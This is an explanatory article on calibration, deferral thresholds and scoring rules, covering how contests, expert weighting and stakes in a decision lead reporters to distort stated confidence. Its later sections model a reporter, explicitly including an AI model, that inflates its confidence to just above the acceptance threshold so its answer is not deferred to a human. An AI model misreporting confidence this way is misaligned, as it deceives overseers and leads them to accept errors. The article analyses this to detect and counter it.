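# Stated confidence under incentives: how rewards distort it, what that does to deferral decisions, and how calibration checks can detect it

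## Stated confidence, calibration and the deferral threshold

A stated confidence is the probability that a person or an AI model assigns to its own answer or action being right. A radiologist who calls a shadow benign may add that she is 90% sure, and a language model will give a percentage with its answer if the user asks for one. If the number is too low, the case goes to a second doctor, a human reviewer or a more expensive model. Otherwise, the answer stands.

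The reporter is whoever states the confidence number, and the decider is whoever acts on it. The decider accepts when it lets the reporter's answer stand and defers when it passes the case to the fallback. Sometimes one system is both reporter and decider. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that a software agent built on a language model chooses between accepting and deferring with every action it takes, since it could always have stopped and asked a human. Problems arise when the reporter stands to gain or lose by the number it states. Understanding them requires first knowing what a good report looks like and how the decider should use it.

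### Calibration and discrimination

Reports are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In an example from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), a weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days to which he gives a 30% chance of rain. A single case can't show whether a reporter is calibrated, because even a calibrated reporter should be wrong on three in ten answers given with 70% confidence. Checking calibration therefore requires many reports, grouped by stated probability.

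Suppose a reporter has answered 200 questions and used only four levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 60 | 27 | 45% | 5 |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 |

This reliability table shows a reporter who is well calibrated at the lowest confidence level and increasingly overconfident at higher ones. The average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each row, is (40 × 0 + 60 × 5 + 60 × 10 + 40 × 15) / 200 = 7.5 percentage points. This is usually called the expected calibration error, which *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) defines as the average absolute difference between a report and the frequency observed among cases with that report. Real reporters use more than four values. If every report is different, each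 row holds one answer, so its observed frequency is either 0% or 100% and the gap means very little. Analysts therefore group nearby reports into bins, such as 65% to 75%, and compare the average report in each bin with the observed frequency there.

The gaps enter as absolute values because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. Such errors nearly cancelled for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed decisions to a human. The estimate averaged 80%, close to the true accuracy of 78%, but on individual groups of cases it ranged from 38 points too low, among loan applications, to 27 points too high, among Wikipedia comments that the model had to judge toxic or not.

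A reporter can have a calibration error of zero without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The reporter in the table was right on 105 of 200 questions, so it could have stated 52.5% every time. The table would then have one row, with no gap between confidence and accuracy. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain. Such reports are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to send to a reviewer, because every answer has the same stated confidence.

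The constant report lacks discrimination, which is how well reports separate cases that turn out right from those that turn out wrong. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it without a curve, as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Perfect sorting scores 1 and a constant report scores 0.5. The reporter in the table scores about 0.67, so its confidence reports carry some information about which answers are right, even though they are overconfident.

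A model can also be good at a task but poor at discrimination. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model plays a game and passes its least confident decisions to a slower model that reasons at length. Choosing those decisions by confidence worked better than choosing them at random for only some of the fast models. For two others it did no better than random choice, even though they were the most accurate of the models used without special training.

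The opposite combination, good discrimination with poor calibration, also occurs. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* illustrates it with a model that gives a high-risk patient a 7% risk and a low-risk patient 1%, where the observed risks are 70% and 10%. A decider with good records can correct this by reading "7%" as 70%, and Dawid mentions that statisticians have often suggested such relabelling. Poor discrimination is the worse defect in the sense that relabelling cannot restore information that a constant report never contained.

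In practice, though, people often take the number at face value, and when they do, good discrimination can make bad calibration more dangerous. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested language models on diagnosing rare diseases and found that their stated confidence was far too high, while discrimination ranged from near chance to an AUROC of 0.90 for the best of the smaller models. A clinician who has noticed that a model's higher-confidence answers are usually more accurate has some reason to trust its stated confidence, and will trust it too much. According to *Calibration*, a paper on predictive models in medicine, systematic reviews have found that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination.

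### Matching the belief and matching the world

"Calibrated" has two meanings that are often confused. So far it has meant that stated confidence matches how often the reporter is right, but it can also mean that stated confidence matches what the reporter believes.

Suppose a surgeon believes she is right 90% of the time and says so, but is right only 75% of the time. She has reported her belief honestly, but her stated confidence doesn't match how often she is right. A colleague with the same belief and the same accuracy, who says 75% to stay out of trouble, gives a number that matches his accuracy but not his belief. When a reporter is honest and has accurate beliefs, stated confidence matches both.

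Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain that he will turn out calibrated in the long run. This holds for any sufficiently long selection of days, provided that the choice of each day doesn't depend on that day's outcome. Dawid considered this a problem for the theory, because real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and a sensible one knows it. The theorem is little help to an outsider, who can't tell from a gap in the reliability table alone whether the forecaster's belief was wrong or he misstated it.

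Researchers on language models have separate names for the two properties. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that most work takes the "factual" perspective, which compares confidence with correctness and leaves open whether the words reflect the model's internal beliefs. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls the second property faithful calibration. It scores a response by averaging the gap between how decisive each sentence sounds to a human reader and how confident the model is internally, then subtracting that average from 1. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a model whose tone is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5. Researchers can't observe internal confidence directly, so they have to estimate it too.

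### The deferral threshold

Now take the decider's side. Let accepting be worth S if the reporter is right and F if the reporter is wrong, and let deferring be worth D either way, with F below D and D below S. If the reporter is right with probability p, accepting is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. The decider should accept when this is at least D, which rearranges to

p ≥ (D − F) / (S − F).

The right-hand side is the deferral threshold, which is the deferral value D minus the failure value, divided by the success value minus the failure value. It depends only on the payoffs, so the decider can set it before seeing any reports. This assumes that D is the same for every case. If the fallback is a human who also struggles with hard cases, D is lower for those cases, and so is the threshold.

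The running example from here on assumes that success is worth 1, failure 0 and deferral 0.4, so the threshold is (0.4 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.4. Success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reporter knows the probability in each case and states it honestly. Accepting a case with probability 0.7 is worth 0.3 more than deferring it, while accepting one with probability 0.2 is worth 0.2 less.

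Averaged over all cases, the decider's policies compare as follows, measured from what it would get by deferring every time:

| Policy | Average payoff above always deferring |
|---|---|
| Accept when the honest report is 0.4 or more | 0.18 |
| Always accept | 0.10 |
| Defer 40% of cases at random | 0.06 |

The first figure is the area of a triangle. The gain from accepting rises from 0 at p = 0.4 to 0.6 at p = 1, so the average gain across all cases is 0.6 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.18. Accepting everything yields an average success rate of 0.5, which is 0.10 above the deferral value. Honest reports therefore add 0.08, all of it from deferring cases below 0.4 that the decider would otherwise have accepted. If the reporter instead gives 50% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the decider accepts every case and the reports add nothing.

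DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead write the payoffs as costs, with zero for a correct action, an error cost for a wrong one and a smaller labour cost for deferring to a human. The agent should act only when its probability of being correct is at least 1 − (labour cost / error cost), which is 75% if an error costs four times as much as a human check. They also prove that a constant bias in the probability estimate, in either direction, raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. In their tests, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

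A common version in tests of language models lets the model answer or abstain. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. The formula then gives a threshold of (0 + λ) / (1 + λ) = λ/(1 + λ). This is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.8 when λ is 4 and about 0.99 when λ is 100. The running example's threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a λ of two thirds.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) wrote these penalties into the prompt and varied λ from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence barely changed, as it should, since a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. But the models also kept answering nearly every question when they should mostly have abstained. The researchers then applied the threshold to the stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the models decide. On a very hard set of exam questions,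 with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models; Gemini-3-Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

All ten scores were still below zero, however, and abstaining on every question would have earned zero. The formula was correct, but the confidence values fed into it were far too high. Gemini-3-Flash had a calibration error of about 50 points. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that calibration simplifies decisions that rest on a prediction. It does so because, if cases with a report of v succeed with frequency v, for every v, the decider can use the report in the formula without adjusting it.

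In a looser sense, a committee defers when it follows whichever member sounds surest, and the same comparison applies. Suppose the alternative to one adviser's answer is that of a second adviser, who is right with probability 0.6. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the deferral value and the threshold are both 0.6, so the committee should follow the first adviser if his probability of being right is above 0.6. Following the member who sounds surest is a good policy only to the extent that members who sound surer are more likely to be right.

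### Paying for the belief

Paying a reporter for accuracy can encourage it to state its belief, but the wrong payment rule rewards exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of paying a forecaster the probability she assigned to the weather that occurs. If she believes 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain and reports those probabilities, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, her expected payment rises to 0.70.

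A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability report whose expected value is highest when the report equals the reporter's belief. (Some authors let other reports tie with the belief and call the stronger version, which is the one meant here, "strictly proper".) The best-known example is the Brier score, or squared-error score. Write y = 1 if the answer is right and y = 0 if it is wrong. The reporter who states r loses (r − y)². If its belief is p, it expects to lose

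p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The first is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. Reporting r with a belief of p raises the expected penalty by (r − p)². Neyman uses a version that adds the squared errors for both outcomes, right and wrong, which doubles every figure and changes nothing else.

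Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Its penalty is unlimited for a reporter who called something impossible and then saw it occur. All proper rules share a geometry that Neyman sets out. An honest reporter's expected score, plotted against its belief, is a curve that always bends upwards. If a reporter states r, its expected score lies on the straight line that touches the curve at r and is below it everywhere else. The vertical distance between the line and the curve at the true belief p is the expected score lost by misreporting. For the Brier score, this distance is (r − p)².

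The Brier score rewards discrimination as well as calibration. In the running example, an honest reporter loses 1/6 (about 0.17) per case on average, while one who always says 50% loses 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, so only the Brier score distinguishes them. A Brier score alone, good or bad, therefore doesn't establish whether a reporter is calibrated. Hartline and colleagues note that a calibrated predictor's squared error need not shrink towards zero, however large the sample, because the p(1 − p) term remains.

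So a decider who rewards the reporter by the Brier score and applies the threshold seems to have everything it needs, provided that the reporter cares only about maximizing its expected score. Some accuracy rewards distort the report even then, but the larger problem is that the reporter may also care whether the decider accepts. The threshold was derived for p, the probability of success, but the decider sees only the report r and treats it as the reporter's belief. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models a reporter who is already rewarded for accuracy but also has a stake, which the score leaves out, in a decision that someone else makes from the same report. In the running example, a reporter who believes 0.3 can state 0.4 and get its answer accepted. The misreport lowers its expected score by (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. If acceptance is worth more to it than that, it does better by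 misreporting, and the decider who follows the threshold accepts a case worth 0.3 when deferring would have brought 0.4.

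## Payments for accuracy that still distort the report

Suppose the reporter doesn't care whether the decider accepts its answer and only wants to earn as much as it can from a payment for accuracy. If the payment follows a proper scoring rule and the reporter maximizes its expected score, it does best by reporting its true confidence. But some payments that seem reasonable aren't proper, and a proper score no longer ensures honesty once an organizer converts it into a ranking or a share of influence. Real people also don't always maximize their expected score, even when someone tells them how.

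### Linear scoring

An obvious way to pay for accuracy is 1 minus the absolute error. With only two outcomes, this is the rule that rewarded Neyman's weather forecaster for claiming certainty. A reporter who states r earns r if its answer is right and 1 − r if it is wrong. With a belief of p, it expects

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r.

The expected payment is a straight line in the report r, so the best report is 100% if the reporter's belief p is above 0.5 and 0% if it is below. A reporter who believes 0.7 earns 0.58 on average by saying so and 0.70 by claiming to be certain. Squared error avoids this because each step towards 100% adds more to the penalty for a wrong answer than the previous step did, so eventually a further step lowers the expected payment.

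In the running example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, answers with a stated confidence of 100% would be right 75% of the time and answers with 0% would be right 25% of the time, a calibration error of 25 points. The decider wrongly defers the cases between 0.4 and 0.5, but its average gain over always deferring falls only from 0.18 to 0.175.

That is only because the threshold of 0.4 happens to be close to 0.5. If deferring were worth 0.8, honest reports would raise the payoff by 0.02 over always deferring, while accepting every answer with a stated 100% would lower it by 0.025. The decider would do better to ignore these exaggerated reports and always defer. Relabelling "100%" as "75%" would stop it from accepting bad cases but wouldn't help it find the good ones, because a reporter gives the same number whether it believes 0.51 or 0.99, which economists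 call pooling.

### Contests with one prize

Outside the laboratory, organizations rarely pay forecasters by a proper score. They usually rank forecasters by their scores and reward those at the top (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). Netflix offered $1 million for the best algorithm to predict film ratings. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid their travel to a conference. One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer.

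Paying only the most accurate forecaster also changes what a forecaster should report. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, the lowest squared error wins, and a random draw settles ties. If everyone is honest, each wins one time in ten. If one of them reports 71% instead, she is the closest whenever the event happens, so she expects to win 70% of the time. Her expected squared error rises by 0.0001, but that doesn't matter to her because her pay depends only on her rank.

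Her rivals can reason in the same way. If all nine of them moved to 100%, she would do better to say 0% and win alone 30% of the time. In one stable outcome, seven forecasters say 100% and three say 0%. The seven share a 70% chance of the prize and the three share a 30% chance, so each still wins one time in ten and nobody gains by switching. All ten believe the probability is 70%, but each reports an extreme. Averaging the reports still recovers the 70%, but a decider who relies on any one of them is badly misled.

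In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) used a model to show that even forecasters who value a proper score as well as beating a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. Forecasters with well-calibrated beliefs then look overconfident, although Lichtendahl and Winkler add that a decision-maker who knows about the competition can adjust for it.

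Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, and openly explained his strategy. He built one model of American college basketball games and another of what his competitors would probably submit, then searched for the forecasts most likely to finish in the top five.

Exaggeration lowers a forecaster's expected score but spreads out the possible scores, which helps a forecaster who would otherwise lose. A forecaster who is far ahead wants less spread. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) describe a folklore belief that forecasters report honestly once a contest covers enough events, and they prove it false in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*.

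Suppose the leader knows that the more likely outcome of every event has a 90% chance, while her only rival knows nothing and always says 50%. The rival's average squared error is 0.25 whatever happens. If the leader honestly says 90%, she wins only if the more likely outcome occurs in more than 70% of the events. If she says 70% instead, she wins if it occurs in more than 60% of them. Her expected squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.13, but over ten events her chance of winning rises from about 96% to 99%.

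Monroe and colleagues show that with these 90% chances and at least 32 events, shading every report by 20 points beats any nearly honest strategy if the other forecasters are nearly honest, so adding events doesn't solve the problem. They also find that two forecasters can be approximately honest when both think they can win and are unsure enough about each other's reports. These conditions are more plausible when a contest has fairly few events, because over many events the better forecaster builds a clear lead.

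### Contests that restore honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some misreport must sometimes do as well as the truth. A lottery in which a better score raises the chance of winning the prize avoids this problem.

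The details of the lottery matter. An obvious version sets each forecaster's chance at her score divided by the total of everyone's scores. This fails because the total depends on the outcome, so a point of score is worth more when the others have done badly. Witkowski and colleagues subtract instead of dividing, an idea they take from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who centred each forecaster's payment on the average payment to the others. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1,

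chance of winning = (1 + own score − average score of the others) / n.

A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, she does that by reporting what she believes. If one of the ten forecasters who believe 70% exaggerates to 100%, her chance of winning now falls from 10% to 9.1%.

The drawback is that luck largely decides who wins the prize. A forecaster who foresaw the outcome perfectly would win only about 12% of the time against nine rivals who gave that outcome a 70% chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for one event and two forecasters, under mild conditions, no other contest that makes honesty optimal picks the better forecaster more often. With many events, it is better to hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the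 number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But honesty is then optimal only if forecasters see the events as unrelated, which they wouldn't for, say, different states' results in one election.

Lotteries also don't remove the incentive to seek the prestige of first place. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that reputation may be worth more than any difference in expected prize money, and that people who enter many contests can choose which results to publicize.

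### Experts who compete for weight

Some decision-makers consult the same experts repeatedly and give more weight to those who have done well. A standard method, multiplicative weights, starts all experts with equal weight. After each round, it multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is a step size, and then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that this invites misreporting even when the loss is squared error. The cause is again the division. Suppose ten experts have equal weights and the step size is one half. Nine of them call an event impossible, and the tenth believes it has a 50% chance. If he reports 50%, he loses 0.25 whether or not the event happens and keeps 87.5% of his weight before the division. After the division, he holds 16.3% of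 the total weight if the event happens, because his rivals have lost half their weight, but only 8.9% if it doesn't.

He therefore gains by shifting his report towards the outcome on which his rivals would score badly, and his best report is about 62%. This raises his expected share only from 12.57% to 12.66%, but the method still gives him a reason to study his rivals instead of the event.

Freeman and colleagues replace the loss with a relative loss:

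new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)),

where the average uses the current weights. The new weights add up to 1 without any division. An expert's expected weight in the next round is now a constant minus a multiple of his expected loss, so he should minimize that loss by reporting his belief. In the example, moving from 50% to 62% slightly lowers his expected share.

The pool loses little accuracy this way. Over T rounds with K experts, its expected total loss exceeds that of the best single expert by at most 2√(T ln K). For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 96, or just under 0.1 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound per round shrinks as T grows. When Freeman and colleagues tried the method on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest, it did almost as well as multiplicative weights.

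The honesty guarantee covers only experts who think one round ahead. An expert who hopes for a prize at the end, or who wants influence over the whole period, might still gain from misreporting. Freeman and colleagues proposed a method that keeps such experts honest, but only simulations suggested that the pool would perform well. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first method proven both to keep these experts honest and to make the pool perform well.

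Before each round, their method reruns a lottery over all the past rounds. For each past round, it draws one expert at random and gives him a penalty point with probability 1/2 + 1/4 × his loss in that round. The expert with the fewest points supplies the next forecast. An honest report minimizes an expert's expected chance of a penalty point, which gives him the best chance of being selected in every later round. As with the separate lotteries, this holds only if he regards the rounds as unrelated.

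The bound on the pool's excess loss grows with √(TN) log T, where N is the number of experts, compared with √(T log N) for the best methods when all experts are honest anyway. With 1,000 experts, the factor that depends on N is about 32 instead of 2.6. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that some extra loss of this kind is unavoidable but haven't proved it.

### Risk aversion and payment in lottery tickets

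People who dislike risk don't maximize their expected score when the score is money. Suppose a person is paid 1 − (r − y)² dollars, where r is the probability she reports and y is 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. If she believes 80% and says so, she earns $0.96 if she is right and $0.36 if she is wrong. If she says 50%, she earns $0.75 either way. Moving her report from 80% towards 50% lowers her average earnings but narrows their spread, so a risk-averse person will report less than 80%. If her utility is the square root of the payment, her best report is about 74%.

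Experimenters noticed long ago that reports tended to be too close to 50%, and many came to blame risk aversion. The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui introduced in 2013, was meant to correct this by having the report set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Because the reporter gets either the whole prize or nothing, her attitude to risk no longer matters, as long as she prefers a higher chance of winning to a lower one.

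In Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, the prize was $8 and the question was whether a randomly chosen urn was red or blue. The last column below combines the two chances for someone who knows that red has an 80% chance:

| Stated chance of red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
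| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of the honest figure lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. The more noticeable effect is that it raises the chance of winning on blue from 36% to 51%.

### What people did when they saw the incentives

The difficulty in testing any such rule is that nobody can observe a belief directly. Danz and colleagues got round this by telling their subjects, undergraduates in Pittsburgh, the chance of red in each of ten rounds. It was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The first task in each round was simply to report that chance back, and any other answer counted as a false report. (Subjects then saw balls drawn from the urn and revised their guesses.)

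Every group heard that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 people each, differed in what else they learned about the payment:

| Information about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
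| A verbal description of the rule, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy is best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

So seeing the incentives made people less honest. Half of the subjects who had only the assurance reported correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who saw the figures. With full information, the false reports were off by 17 points on average, too much to be small slips.

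When subjects had full information and the known chance wasn't 50%, 28.3% of reports moved from that chance towards the centre and 17.2% towards the nearer extreme. The difference between those two shares is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.058). The difference between groups is much clearer, because only 5.8% of reports moved towards the centre when subjects had just the assurance. Another group saw no figures in advance but learned after each round what chance of winning their guesses had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

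Some of the distortion came from difficulty in combining the two chances, to which Danz and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the false reports away from 50%. The calculator removed the pull towards the centre, but subjects still made false reports. Some people also seem to like hedging. When 162 other subjects chose directly among the pairs of chances, with no mention of beliefs, most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and they strayed towards the centre more often than towards the nearer extreme. Several subjects in the main experiment explained that saying 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whatever happened.

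Risk aversion doesn't explain this, because a separate measure of subjects' risk attitudes didn't predict who misreported. The same was true when Danz and colleagues tested ordinary squared-error payments, where false reports also rose with information, from 25.6% to 39.2%. The earlier explanation that led to the lottery tickets may have been wrong, or at least incomplete.

The effect also appeared when participants reported their own beliefs, a less artificial task than repeating back a known number. Danz and colleagues reran a well-known study of gender and competition, in which participants estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. When participants were given no figures for the payment, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than women's at equal performance, consistent with the original finding that men were more confident. When they were given the figures,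 the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A researcher who had used only the version with figures would have concluded that there was no confidence gap.

For deferral, a pull towards the centre matters most when it moves the report across the threshold. In the running example, the threshold is 0.4. A reporter who believes 0.3 and moves 17 points towards the centre states 0.47, so the decider accepts a case it should have deferred. Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions with starker payments, such as whether the probability is above the relevant cutoff, which is all the decider needs to know here.

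A decider who asks for a number can't correct the answer without knowing how the reporter is paid. Under linear scoring, a stated 100% may come from a belief of 55%, so the decider should adjust it downward. The leader of a contest who states 70% may believe 90%, in which case the decider should raise the number. Knowing that the rule is proper isn't enough either. The binarized rule is proper for anyone who wants the best chance of winning, yet more than half the reports away from 50% were false when people could see exactly how it paid.

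## When the report also decides who acts

A reporter that cares what the decider does next may misreport, even under a proper scoring rule that it fully understands. The confidence it states affects the decision as soon as the decider reads it and the reporter's score once the outcome is known, but only the score rewards honesty.

### The mayor and the weather forecaster

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) models an expert who has a stake in the decision. In its example, a small-town mayor must hold a ceremony either in the park or in a private banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain and rents the hall if it is above the threshold at which the two venues are equally good for her. But the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets some satisfaction, or a small kickback, if the ceremony takes place there.

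Suppose the threshold is 30%, the forecaster believes 20%, and the town charges him $1,000 times his squared error. Saying 30% instead of 20% costs him an extra $10 on average. If the kickback is worth $50, he says 30%, and the mayor rents a hall even though the park was the better choice.

Boutilier calls the benefit from the decision the expert's inherent utility. The expert maximizes the sum of score and inherent utility, but a proper scoring rule only ensures that honesty maximizes the expected score. The inherent utility changes only at the threshold, because all reports on the same side of it lead to the same venue. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by exaggerating beyond 30%, and the lie that changes the venue with the least loss of expected score is a report right at the threshold. If an honest forecast would already lead the mayor to choose the venue he wants, he has no reason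 to lie.

The same conflict arises inside organizations. Boutilier mentions a company division that misstates demand for certain products to steer research money its way. Another of his examples is a hiring committee member who misstates the odds that a candidate will go elsewhere, so that the committee makes offers in an order that helps the member's favourite. Boutilier's remedy is a compensation payment that cancels the expert's gain from the decision, but the decider must know how large that gain is.

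### One number, two payments

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* applies this model to a reporter who wants the decider to accept its answer. The reporter states r, believes p and maximizes

−β(r − p)² + γ × (chance of acceptance at r).

The first term is the expected loss from misreporting under squared error. β is how much the reporter loses per unit of squared error, and γ is how much acceptance is worth to it. Only the ratio γ/β affects the report. If the reporter pays $100 times its squared error and acceptance is worth $9, the ratio is 0.09. β and γ don't have to be amounts of money. For an AI model, the ratio can represent how much its training rewards permission to act relative to accuracy.

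In the running example, suppose the decider takes reports at face value and accepts at 0.4 or above, while γ/β is 0.09. A reporter who believes less than 0.4 can still secure acceptance by stating 0.4. This costs it β(0.4 − p)² and brings it γ, so the lie pays if

(0.4 − p)² < 0.09,

which means if p is between 0.1 and 0.4. Stating more than 0.4 would cost more and bring nothing extra, so all these reporters state exactly 0.4. Those below 0.1 would lose too much by stating 0.4, and those above it can be honest and still have their answers accepted. With β set to 1, the sums for a few beliefs are:

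| Belief | Cost of stating 0.4 | Value of acceptance | Best report | Decider's gain over deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1225 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.0625 | 0.09 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.0100 | 0.09 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.39 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| 0.60 | not needed | 0.09 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

The decider wrongly accepts 30% of all cases. These cases all have a stated confidence of 40%, but on average they come true only 25% of the time, the midpoint between 10% and 40%. Accepting one is therefore worth 0.15 less than deferring it on average, which is a loss of 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 per case over all cases. Honest reports would have added 0.08 to the decider's payoff from accepting everything, so this loss cancels more than half of that gain. The decider's advantage over always deferring falls from 0.18 to 0.135.

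Boutilier notes that the motive to misreport is strongest next to the threshold, where the two decisions are almost equally good for the decider. This limits the damage from small stakes. In the example, reporters between 0.25 and 0.4 cause a quarter of the loss, and the equally large group between 0.1 and 0.25 causes the rest.

The lies are also cheap for the reporter. They raise its average squared error by only 0.009, from about 0.167 to 0.176.

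A decider who keeps records might notice that reports of exactly 0.4 come true too rarely and start deferring those cases. This would restore the right decisions until reporters found out and began reporting 0.41. A decider who anticipates the inflation can do better by raising the threshold by the right amount beforehand. The reserve report, discussed later, uses this idea.

With the threshold left at 0.4, reporters inflate by up to √(γ/β), and the decider loses half of γ/β. Quadrupling the accuracy payment β halves the greatest inflation, from 30 points to 15, and cuts the loss to a quarter, from 0.045 to about 0.011. If γ/β is more than 0.16, even a reporter who is certain of being wrong will state 0.4, so the decider accepts everything and the reports have no effect on the decision.

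*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for honest paid advice, which is that the pay an adviser expects to lose by misreporting exceeds his stake in the decision plus an allowance for any influence his report has on how someone later judges it. Higher pay can meet this condition if only a few beliefs are possible. If beliefs came in steps of 0.1, the most tempted adviser would be the one at 0.3, who would lose 0.01β by stating 0.4, so any stake smaller than that would be harmless. But when beliefs can take any value, an adviser at 0.399 loses almost nothing by stating 0.4, so higher pay reduces the range of beliefs at which advisers lie but doesn't eliminate it.

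### Gradual acceptance and small stakes

Not every decider uses a sharp threshold. A manager might check fewer answers the more confident the reporter is, so that the chance of acceptance climbs gradually with the stated confidence. For smooth rules like this and small stakes, *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* gives a general formula:

distortion ≈ stake × slope of the acceptance rule / curvature of the score.

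The stake is γ. The slope is the increase in the chance of acceptance per unit of stated confidence. The curvature is how quickly the marginal penalty for misreporting rises as the report moves away from the belief. For squared error, it is 2β everywhere.

The formula comes from comparing the cost and the benefit of one more small step. Near the honest report, misreporting costs almost nothing: a lie of one point costs 0.0001β and a lie of two points costs 0.0004β. The chance of acceptance, however, rises from the first step. The reporter keeps going until the next step costs as much as it brings. At a report r, the cost per unit is 2β(r − p) and the benefit per unit is γ × slope, so the reporter stops when

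r − p = γ × slope / (2β).

If the chance of acceptance equals the stated confidence, the slope is 1. With γ/β at 0.09, everyone then overstates by 4.5 points, except people whose belief is above 95.5%, who report 100%. A decider who knows the ratio can subtract 4.5 points from any report below 100% to recover the reporter's belief. A steeper rule distorts reports more. If acceptance climbs from 0% to 100% between reports of 30% and 50%, the slope there is 5, and a γ/β of 0.004 shifts a report within that range by 1 point, compared with 0.2 points when the slope is 1.

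The straight-line rule makes the distortion easy to undo, but it chooses cases poorly. It accepts about a quarter of the cases with a success probability of 0.2 and defers about 15% of those with a probability of 0.8. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* proves that a straight-line rule is never best for the decider, as long as the stake is small enough for some threshold to sort the cases. The decider wants acceptance to change abruptly at the point where accepting becomes worthwhile, which gives reporters near that point a strong reason to lie.

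The formula doesn't cover a sharp threshold, where the slope is infinite at one point and zero elsewhere. When the stakes are tiny, with γ/β at 0.0001, the straight-line rule moves reports by 0.005 percentage points, but a threshold still moves some by a full percentage point.

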